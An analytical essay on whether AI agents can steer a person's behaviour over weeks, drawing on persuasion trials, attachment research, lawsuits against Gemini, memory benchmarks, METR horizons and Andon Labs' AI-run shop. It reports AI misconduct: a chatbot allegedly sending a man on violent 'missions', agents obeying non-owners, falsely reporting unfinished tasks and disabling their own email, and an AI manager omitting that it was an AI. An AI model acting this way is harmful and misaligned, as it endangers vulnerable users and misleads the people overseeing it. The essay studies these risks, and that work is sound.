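Over several weeks, the effect of a conversation can fade, hold steady, or build as further conversations add to it. If it fades, an agent that judged the volunteer's mood correctly on Thursday and raised their enthusiasm may have to start almost from nothing the following week. Gausen describes influence as "something that accumulates with time" and says it can increase with repeated exposure. If that is generally true, trials of single conversations understate what an agent could do in six weeks. But researchers usually measure opinions within minutes of the last message, so the same trials overstate it if effects mostly fade.

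### A simple model of repeated contact

Suppose each weekly contact adds *a* points to the volunteer's enthusiasm, and a share *r* of the total remains at the next contact. Just after contact number *n*, the total is a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). If *r* is below 1, the total rises toward a/(1 − r) but never exceeds it.

If each weekly conversation adds 5 points and half the effect survives to the next week, the totals after each conversation are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 10. They level off there because a volunteer at 10 loses 5 points during the week, and the next conversation only restores those 5. The effect therefore builds for the first month and then holds. If the agent stops writing, the effect halves every week. Repetition alone does not necessarily give anyone control over the volunteer, however long it continues.

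The ceiling depends heavily on how much survives (the numbers are invented):

| Share surviving each week | Total after six weekly contacts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 9.8 | 10 |
| 80% | 18.4 | 25 |
| All | 30 | None, until the scale runs out |

### What remains after one month and after ten

David Rand, a senior author of two December 2025 papers on AI persuasion, told AFP that around half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and one-third in the United States, according to Vanguard. The American effect was already small. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes six-minute chats that moved the other side's voters by less than four points, so a third of that is little more than one point. The British figure may be too high, since a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained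 after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

These figures are less reassuring than the invented example. If half of an effect survives four weeks and it fades at a steady rate, about 84% survives each week. The combined effect of weekly contacts that each add 5 points would then level off at about 31 points, or about 21 with the American figure.

But that assumes the fifth conversation adds as much as the first, and by then the volunteer has heard most of the arguments. If each conversation adds only 70% as much as the one before, the total peaks at about 9 points in the fourth week and then falls, even though the agent keeps writing. Trust could instead make later conversations more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, so no persuasion trial supports either version of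 the model.

Until recently, the longest follow-up of conversational AI persuasion was two months, in a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand which found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new opinion ratings from 2,782 of the people who had talked with AI systems, elite debaters and other human persuaders. For most, about ten months had passed since the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

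About 14% of the AI's effect was therefore left. If half had disappeared every month, only about 0.1% would have remained after ten, so the effect seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, and the true ten-month effect could plausibly be from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers had also not preregistered the follow-up. Still, participants who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not have kept it up for ten months.

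If part of each conversation's effect lasted, repeated conversations would add up, though slowly. If each had a 5-point effect and 14% of it were permanent, six weekly conversations would leave a lasting effect of about 4 points, and a year of them about 36, provided the agent always had something new to say.

In the only long follow-up of behaviour, researchers offered participants the same £1 choice again about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. They detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the professional canvassers. A conversation in week one would therefore probably do little for the volunteer's attendance months later.

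The park agent doesn't have to rely on that talk, however. It can write again on Friday evening, so the effect only has to last one night. Fading matters most when an agent can no longer contact the person, because otherwise its influence depends on whether the person keeps answering.

### A month with the same AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

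The AI was Llama 3.1, a freely available model. The researchers made it colder or warmer by subtracting or adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal calculations. The coldest of the five versions was formal and distant. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and behaved as if it wanted a relationship. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with an AI that either did or did not remember earlier chats.

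In this one trial, one effect faded, one held steady and one grew. The extra appeal of the warm versions faded. At the first session people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. The sense that the AI was more a friend than a tool was about 14 points stronger with the warm versions, and it formed within a week and then hardly changed. Attachment grew. The sadness people felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Much of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so the approaching farewell may explain it as well as repeated contact does.

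Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking the AI and wanting it. When they classified people by each person's own trend, 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, and for 45% both rose together. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to want the AI more while liking it less. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put people off. By their measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak.

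Conversations with the warm versions briefly lifted people's mood, though less so as the month went on, and four weeks of them had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who talked about personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy. Giving the AI memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed whether the AI had it.

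One result comes closer to persuasion: after a month with a warm version, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The belief seems to need repetition to form, but a single conversation may also have shifted it briefly, with the effect fading over the following four weeks.

People who are attached to an AI will not necessarily do what it asks, and this trial did not test whether they would, because its AI had no goal for them and made no requests. The closest measure was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. The warm versions raised reliance by less than 3 points, compared with 10 for feeling understood. At the end, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, which is a real action but takes very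 little effort. Attachment would help the park agent mainly by keeping the volunteer answering. People in the seven-day texting experiment did receive a request after friendly contact, but only one.

### What ordinary conversations show

People in trials talk to an AI because researchers pay them to, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used Claude models to look for signs that a user was forming false beliefs, letting the AI make moral judgements for them, or letting it decide personally important actions, which the researchers call action distortion.

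In its study, Anthropic reports that about 1 in 6,000 conversations had severe *potential* for action distortion, meaning the user left many decisions to Claude. Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The second rate can be as high as the first because it also includes conversations with only moderate potential.

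The rate of actual distortion is probably an underestimate, since a user who regrets a message may never return to that conversation to say so. Even at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 18,000 cases. The ratings are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement.

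Help with a goal the person already had isn't sustained steering, though some of these conversations look a good deal like it. In one common pattern, Claude wrote a user's romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, choosing the emojis and specifying how many hours to wait before sending. The user sent what Claude wrote and came back for the next instruction. But the romance was the user's own goal, and Anthropic stresses that people asked for this help and gave up their judgement voluntarily, without Claude pushing them in a particular direction.

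When Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs, the problem usually grew during the conversation, as users sought agreement, got it and built on it. When users delegated actions, the problem usually stayed at about the same level. Users rated conversations with the potential for these problems more favourably than average, but their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Ratings did not fall when users had acted on a false belief, and most of those users went on believing it. Regret may therefore limit how long people follow instructions but protect them much less against a growing delusion.

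The study observed all of this within single conversations, because privacy rules kept the researchers from linking one user's chats. It therefore can't show whether someone who copied the AI's words in one conversation was still doing so weeks or months later.

### Lawsuits over weeks of contact

Some lawsuits describe contact with one identifiable person over a much longer time. The one best known for describing real-world assignments is *Gavalas v. Google*, which Joel Gavalas filed in California in March 2026 after his 36-year-old son Jonathan died by suicide. The account that follows comes from the family's complaint, which gives only their side and quotes messages selected to support it.

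Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. His family's lawyers say that within days the exchanges resembled a romance, and that Gemini later sent him on "missions" to free what he believed was his conscious AI wife. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports the allegation that he drove more than 90 minutes to a site near Miami airport, prepared for violence, and that there was no attack only because the truck he expected never appeared. Google responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

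The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2026) that "AI is sending people on real-world missions". But even by the family's account, the missions took up much less time than the relationship. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that the complaint covers the seven weeks before his death, while Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes it as placing the violent missions and the suicide in a "four-day descent". That would mean weeks of growing attachment followed by a few days of action, rather than weeks in which the chatbot directed his conduct.

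In a later suit, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers allege that a 13-year-old girl came to exchange thousands of messages a month with Gemini on her school laptop, and that over several months it coached her to hide her distress from her family. If this is accurate, the coaching was repeated over a long period, so it fits the time element of steering better than the Gavalas case does.

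Neither case has a comparison group, and so many people use chatbots that some will be using one when a crisis begins for other reasons. The allegations may still be true, but we can't estimate a rate or an effect from them as we could from a trial.

### Direction or drift

Even if the complaint is entirely accurate, the chatbot could have produced those events in two different ways. One is directed steering, in which the system chooses steps that lead to a goal. The other is drift, in which each reply continues the conversation in a way that fits what came before, and the user and chatbot together shape where the story goes.

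In one alleged exchange, reported by The Indian Express, Gavalas asked whether he was in a very realistic role-playing game, and the chatbot dismissed the doubt. A chatbot would do this if it were protecting a plan to steer him, but also if it had no plan and was carrying on a thriller, because characters in thrillers don't usually agree that they are fictional.

Other details fit drift better. The alleged aim changed from freeing the chatbot to having Gavalas join it in a digital world. The main mission relied on a truck that never came, while a system pursuing a result would have had reason to set tasks that could succeed. The lawyers themselves allege that Google built Gemini to maximise engagement through emotional dependency. On that theory, the goal was continued use and the missions were a by-product.

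Drift can still build up quickly, even if nobody intends it. The simple model levels off because every contact adds the same amount. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues saw false beliefs grow, a stronger belief led the user to ask for more confirmation, so each contact could add more than the last. Suppose half of the total survives each week, as before, but each contact adds 5 points plus 60% of the previous week's total. The total then rises from 5 to 10.5 to 16.6, reaches about 39 in the sixth week instead of 9.8, and keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale.

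A chatbot that follows a vulnerable person's fears wherever they lead may be as dangerous to that person as one that steers them deliberately. It is much less useful to someone who wants a particular outcome, since such a conversation is unlikely to lead a person to spend six Saturdays picking up litter. The lawsuits, if accurate, are better evidence that a chatbot can keep a person engaged for weeks than that anyone can direct its influence toward a chosen goal.

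Anyone with the full records could test whether the chatbot was directing events or drifting by restarting the saved conversation from several points, with a simulated user who gives different answers. If the chatbot was directing events, it should keep returning to the same end by new routes when the user resists or changes the subject. If it was drifting, the endings should vary widely, and a user who asked about dinner instead of federal agents would mostly get answers about dinner.

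## Whether agents stay coherent for weeks

A chatbot can follow a user's lead for weeks without a plan, but an agent that has to get a volunteer to the park on six Saturdays must stay coherent, which means keeping the same goal, facts, commitments and identity across many sessions. Sceptics point to agents that forget or confuse what people told them. People who think persuasion, profiling and access to resources are already enough to steer someone for weeks point to agents' rapid progress on long software tasks.

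### How an agent persists between sessions

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the scaffold saves it. Each time the scaffold runs the model, it must supply all the information the model needs, including who the volunteer is. That text must fit in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

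The limit hardly matters with a single volunteer. If the agent and the volunteer exchange 200 words a day, six weeks of messages come to 8,400 words, or about 11,000 tokens. *MoM* (2026), a paper on memory software, includes a comparison system that reads the whole chat history, up to 131,000 tokens. The park agent could do the same with its much shorter history.

An agent's other work takes up far more space than chat does. The smaller collection in *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a memory test for agents that use websites, holds records of 100 past tasks. They total about 25 million tokens, an average of 250,000 per task. One long search for cheap gloves could produce over 20 times as much text as six weeks of chat.

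When the record outgrows the context window, the scaffold can replace old text with a summary, save notes in files, and search those files for relevant material. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, does all three. OpenClaw adds the agent's instructions and a profile of the user to every prompt. The agent keeps a long-term memory file and a daily log, and can search both by meaning. Before the program compresses old text, it prompts the model to save anything important. Every 30 minutes, it also prompts the model to go through a checklist. The agent therefore persists largely through its files and the timer, and the model has to read those files each time to resume the job.

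### Four ways to lose a fact

The agent may never store the fact. If the volunteer writes that Saturday is fine as long as their mother's carer turns up, software that extracts short facts may save "free on Saturday" and drop the condition. *MemOps* (2026), which compares several kinds of memory system, found that services that keep longer passages with their context did better than those that store short, isolated facts.

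A stored fact is also useless if the agent doesn't find it. One setup that *MoM* examines labels each session with only its date, then returns the five sessions whose labels best match a question. Dates don't help match a question about a bad knee, and the chat histories in that test average about 48 sessions, so five arbitrary ones would include the right session about one time in ten. Labelling sessions by their content gives the search something to match, but the agent still has to decide to search. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) points out that most memory tests supply the question, but the park agent would have to check for knee problems without being asked when it hands out jobs that involve bending down.

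Summaries can introduce errors. One might turn "I'd rather not ask my sister" into "has a sister who could come". If the agent rewrites its summary daily, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of distorting a given fact, the fact has about a 66% chance of remaining accurate after six weeks (0.99^42). Keeping the original messages lets the agent go back and check, though it would need a reason to suspect the summary.

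Finally, a fact may be out of date. If the volunteer moves house, the notes may contain both addresses, and a search can return the old one. *MoM* tests a fix where a model compares statements from different dates and drops the older one if they conflict. That should work for an address, but it is less suited to a volunteer who agreed to bring a friend, backed out, and then agreed again provided the friend got a lift. *MemOps* found that reconstructing a sequence of changes like this was far more fragile than any single memory operation, even for otherwise strong models.

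### From answering questions to acting

The best-known memory tests for chat systems are LoCoMo, from 2024, and LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about long chat histories. *Cognis* (2026) reports that commercial systems showed a 30% drop in accuracy on LongMemEval during sustained interactions. That result predates the current models, and the older tests have become less informative. According to *Chronos* (2026), most LoCoMo sessions fit within modern context windows, and the test doesn't cover facts that change.

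Newer tests are closer to what an agent needs. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) requires answers that combine information from several sessions and don't rely on memories that later events have made invalid. It compares six memory systems fairly by running them all on the same model, GPT-4o mini. But that model is small and old, so poor results would be weak evidence about today's best agents.

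*When Does Memory Help* (2026) introduces MERIT, a test that scores an agent's actions rather than its answers. An agent that correctly recites a volunteer's new address but sends the gloves to the old one would pass a question-and-answer test and fail MERIT. Scoring actions is the right standard for steering, though MERIT may be too strict about some slips. For example, when the agent in the seven-day texting experiment forgot a participant's name, the participant forgave it.

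### Drift in the agent itself

An agent that remembers everything can still change its views. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng describes experiments in which language models read documents or held long conversations, with no further training. After reading 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time. More capable models often shifted more. What a model said about its position did not always match its behaviour, so asking the park agent whether its goal is still six Saturdays is a poor way to check whether it is still working toward them.

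The park agent would read about a tenth as much from its volunteer, though those words would be more pointed. A volunteer who keeps saying that four Saturdays are plenty may convince the agent. The obvious defence is to put the original goal in every prompt, as OpenClaw does with its instruction files. However, OpenClaw agents can edit those files, so a persuasive volunteer might get the agent to rewrite the goal.

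Influence can also carry over into unrelated work. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss a controversial topic and then research something else on the web. After a persuasive conversation, the agents took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more websites than a baseline. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model that was already unstable. Between 63% and 69% of its stances changed and stayed changed when the message used a persuasion tactic, compared with 52% when it used none. The experiment is better evidence that small models change their stances easily than that persuasion in particular causes the change.

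### How long a task agents can finish

The case that agents stay coherent for weeks rests mainly on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

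METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A set of 1,000 one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Steering a volunteer is similar, because a good message in week five depends on the first four weeks.

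The estimates are also imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which analyses an older set of tasks, found that the choice of tasks alone often left a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. It also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.

### The half-life model and its correction

A horizon gives the chance of success at only one length. To extend it to others, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the horizon *h* is its half-life. For a task of length *t*:

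chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 40 hours of work about 36% of the time and at 160 hours less than 2% of the time. But six weeks of contact with a volunteer, at 15 minutes a day, is only 10.5 hours of work, which the agent would complete successfully about 76% of the time.

Ord's explanation matched the sceptics' argument that small failures add up over many steps, and suggested that agents recover badly from mistakes. Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed METR's data with a formula that allows the risk to change as the task goes on:

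chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The risk is constant if *k* is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls with time if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. The table applies the three versions to a 27-hour horizon.

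| Hours of work | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk, as in many agents (k = 0.6) | Falling risk, as in people (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 76% | 67% | 61% |
| 40 | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| 160 | 1.6% | 13% | 26% |

The correction raises the estimated success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. It matters most when high reliability is needed. With constant risk, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time at tasks of about 23 minutes. With *k* at 0.6, it would reach that rate only on tasks of under 90 seconds. Hamilton found that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as this one, and that there are too few long tasks to choose between them.

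Why the risk falls matters a great deal for steering. It may fall because an agent that gets through the start of a task has understood it and seldom goes wrong later. If so, an agent that had to work everything out again each day would face the risky start 42 times. With *k* at 0.6, its chance of getting through all 42 sessions without a failure would be only about 17%. A forum post, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, makes the same argument about dividing a long plan among several agents that each start afresh. Good notes would help because the agent would have to start afresh less often.

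Another possible explanation is that some tasks are easier than others, and the attempts still running after several hours are mostly the easy ones. METR's results give this some support. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If volunteers vary in the same way, an easy-going one stays easy-going, and starting a new session each day lowers the chance of success only slightly. Both explanations may be partly true, and we can't tell from the software data whether the figure for six weeks of contact should be nearer 17% or 67%.

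### Working time and calendar time

Six weeks contain 1,008 hours, and the agent works for about 10 of them. Counting only the hours worked favours the view that agents can already steer people, because 10.5 hours is well within the best horizons. If the trend of the past few years continued, the chance of success under the half-life model would reach 90% in about five months. With *k* at 0.6, reaching 90% would take about eleven months.

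Calendar time supports the sceptics' case, because much can go wrong while the agent is idle. The volunteer may change jobs, make other plans or fall out with the organiser. If there is a 2% chance each day that something important changes without the agent hearing of it, the chance of at least one such change in six weeks is 57%. The half-life model leaves this out because it counts only the risk that builds up while the agent is working. The agent's software can also fail during idle periods. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software upgrade fixed the problem.

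The gaps can help the agent by giving it days to notice a mistake and apologise. Its files also stay intact, while an organiser's memory fades. But it has to use that time to find out what has changed, which takes more than a large context window.

### Why software results may not carry over

A half-written program does not change on its own during the week, and a tester can restore the starting point if an attempt goes badly. METR runs each task several times, but the park agent gets one attempt with each volunteer, who will remember a clumsy first message. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. Software scored every task automatically, no task involved dealing with other agents, and very few punished mistakes, so the tasks differ from steering on all three points.

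The newer tests confirm part of the worry. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Deciding whether to leave a tired volunteer alone this week also takes judgement, and the agent may never learn whether it decided correctly.

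Even within software, real work is harder than the benchmark. With a 27-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts success at about 93% of three-hour tasks and 86% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in the company's own research in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

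If those are treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, the half-life model implies a horizon of roughly three to four hours, and a 7% to 16% chance of completing 10.5 hours of work instead of 76%. Those chances are probably too low, because the success rate fell more slowly with length than constant risk would predict, which again suggests that the risk declines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also notes that some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Even after adjusting for these, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, compared with tasks of several hours on benchmarks.

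These figures come from a few kinds of technical work, so they don't give a rate for steering, but they are a strong reason not to use the 76% figure. An agent might do better with a volunteer than with OpenAI's code, since a friendly reminder is easier to write than a program and needn't be perfect. It might also do worse, because the volunteer can leave.

### Two weeks among other people

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, storage and access to a chat server. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break the agents. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other four on Kimi K2.5, a freely available model.

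The agents remembered facts adequately but kept poor track of what they had done. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. Its operators first had it devise a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. If the park agent recorded a lift as booked when it wasn't, the false entry would stay in its notes, and better retrieval would only make the agent more likely to repeat the error.

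Agents had worse trouble with identity and authority. They sometimes obeyed people other than their owners, and some fell for false identities. One agent promised to keep a secret for someone other than its owner, then disabled its own email program when that person pressed it to delete a message. Any of the 24 volunteers could falsely tell the park agent that the coordinator had cancelled Saturday, as a joke or out of spite, and the agent might pass it on to everyone.

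The study is good evidence that such failures can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, while most park volunteers won't be trying to break anything. The researchers also knowingly ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting several people use one agent. A group could prevent many of these failures by verifying senders and stopping the agent from editing its own instructions.

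The agents' lack of initiative is a less dramatic finding, but it may matter more for steering. OpenClaw let them schedule their own work and pursue a goal unprompted, but they very rarely did so. They usually asked their operators for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. The neighbourhood group can set a timer for Thursday reminders because it knows in advance that it will need them. But it can't predict which evening a volunteer who has said nothing will be about to give up, and an agent that waits for instructions will miss it.

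## Agents that hire and manage people

An agent with money can pay someone else to come when a volunteer is about to give up. It can pay a stranger for a single act, or hire staff and direct them for months. Hiring staff can amount to sustained steering, since an employee may spend weeks on a goal they would otherwise have had nothing to do with. But employees also follow instructions because they want the wage, because a company backs the job, or because working for an AI makes a good story. Those motives would produce much of the same behaviour whoever gave the orders, so anyone measuring the agent's influence has to subtract their effect.

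### Buying a single act

RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 task offers publicly visible there on 20 February. The median pay was $25 a worker, and workers could do more than nine in ten of the tasks from anywhere. Some offers were for help with fraud or fake popularity. Others were for errands, such as taking an item to a particular place in Barcelona at an exact time. The median offer drew 29 applications, so an agent with a little money could easily find people who say they are willing.

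There is much less evidence that people did the work. Posters had marked 37 offers (12.2%) as completed, but 35 of these showed no worker taken on, which is possible because a poster can close an offer at any time. A single offer can also have places for hundreds of workers. The 303 offers had 12,049 places in total, and workers had filled fewer than 3% of them on any reading of the study's figures. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as required and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The $25 is therefore the pay offered, and we don't know how often people would carry out a task for it.

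In the study, 99 of the 303 offers (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning that software sent them to the site without anyone filling in its web form. Of these, 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, and 52 used a key that gives any program access to the site. The share of tasks set by autonomous AI agents may be lower, because a person can write a short script that posts offers or tell a chatbot exactly what to post. The figure can also undercount automation, since an agent that operates a web browser would look like a person. The site's labels don't help identify agents, because they describe the poster as human in 300 of the offers, including all 99 programmatic ones.

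Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some offers told workers to send their results to an address that only works on the poster's own computer. Workers couldn't use that address, but its presence suggests that a program was running there to receive the results. Both signs are good evidence that software posted the offers, but a fixed script would leave the same traces as an AI agent, and neither sign shows who chose the goal.

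Futurism reports that a journalist named Rogers accepted $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, then discovered that the task was a marketing stunt for an AI startup and ignored the agent's follow-up message. By the next day the agent had sent ten more messages, as often as every 30 minutes, asking whether the flowers had arrived. It kept its goal and remembered the task, but it did not track Rogers's current state and treated his refusal as a delay.

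The other case comes from Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company's office agent, Bengt, hired a man by phone to assemble a gym. The man had guessed that he was talking to a bot and didn't mind, because the booking was easy and the payment fast. Bengt paid him ten times the minimum wage. He would presumably have accepted that rate from almost anyone, so the case shows that an agent can spend money effectively, but very little about whether it can persuade.

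Paying people for individual tasks might also make steering unnecessary. If the park agent paid $25 to five people on each of six Saturdays, it would spend $750 and could use different people every week. It could get the park cleaned without steering anyone for weeks, and it wouldn't have to remember who had a bad knee or notice who was tired. The same method could serve a harmful plan, because each worker sees only their own task. It fails when one particular person has to do the task, such as the neighbour with the only key to the tool shed, or when that person wouldn't do it for money.

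### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs went much further with Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company then put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, had the task of opening a shop there and running it profitably. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

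Luna described its job in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening. It said it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to the staff schedule. It referred broken tools and strategic doubts to what it called the Board. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, especially since other agents have reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The evidence that Luna acted independently in hiring is better, because the company's founders told Good Morning America they had only observed.

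Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed about 20 people with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, though founder Lukas Petersson recalled that Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. The founders had expected it to favour applicants who understood AI.

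Luna did not mention in the job listing that the manager was an AI. It explained that doing so would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role", as The Next Web reports. It admitted to being an AI when people asked, and told one applicant who remarked on the camera that it had no face. One of the first two hires told Moneywise that he had been wary because of AI job scams, but came out of the interview impressed, a little jarred and aware that an AI had hired him. He took the job anyway, so his account doesn't fit the idea that people agreed only because they didn't know whom they were working for.

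Andon Labs, rather than Luna, legally employs the shop's staff, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. Other software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks a rule. These protections are sensible, but they complicate the experiment, because Luna can change workers' shifts while a company run by people pays their wages.

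### The lost rota and the lost rule

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. The agent's memory had failed, and its response was crude but reasonable. A human manager who had lost the rota might have done the same.

Luna took much longer to return to its attendance rule. It had written an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder. The handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. The worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals, gave the worker informal warnings and arranged extra training, but didn't apply the rule.

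Luna failed at two of the functions that connect the parts of steering: checking what happened and keeping track of the rule. A worker who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will, on average, be late for the third time at about the fourth shift. With complete records and the handbook in mind, Luna would have owed the worker a formal warning then. Since it recorded only six late arrivals, the third entry would have come at about the eleventh or twelfth shift. Poor checking could therefore explain a delay of seven or eight shifts, assuming that the late arrivals were unexcused, evenly spread and close enough together to count. The rest of the delay came from losing track of the rule, because by the twelfth shift even Luna's incomplete records would have justified a warning.

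People at Andon Labs ended the delay. According to the company's post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory until staff told it to run "a deep memory search". They also asked it to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* reports that Luna, after searching its records, first recommended a formal warning, as the handbook required. It recommended dismissal only after a human manager had described earlier conversations with the worker about performance and asked again about fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

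Andon Labs said this was, as far as it knew, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. The company was open about having had to remind Luna, but the claim still gives the agent too much credit. Luna made the recommendation, but the company prompted it, supplied part of the evidence, and hinted strongly at the answer by asking twice whether the worker was the right fit. People at the company were the ones who changed the plan when the worker did something unexpected, so by that test they were managing the worker with Luna as an adviser.

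Petersson has repeatedly said that a human boss would have acted much sooner, and he presents the episode as reassuring because the agent was not ruthless. The episode is reassuring about harshness, but it is also evidence of a serious weakness in steering people, because the agent had a written rule, cameras in the shop and full authority to issue a warning, and still needed someone to ask.

### Whether a better model would have noticed

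Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. In its announcement, which NDTV reproduces in *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, the company says that Claude Opus 4.8 was the model behind Luna's decision and that most other models would have done the same.

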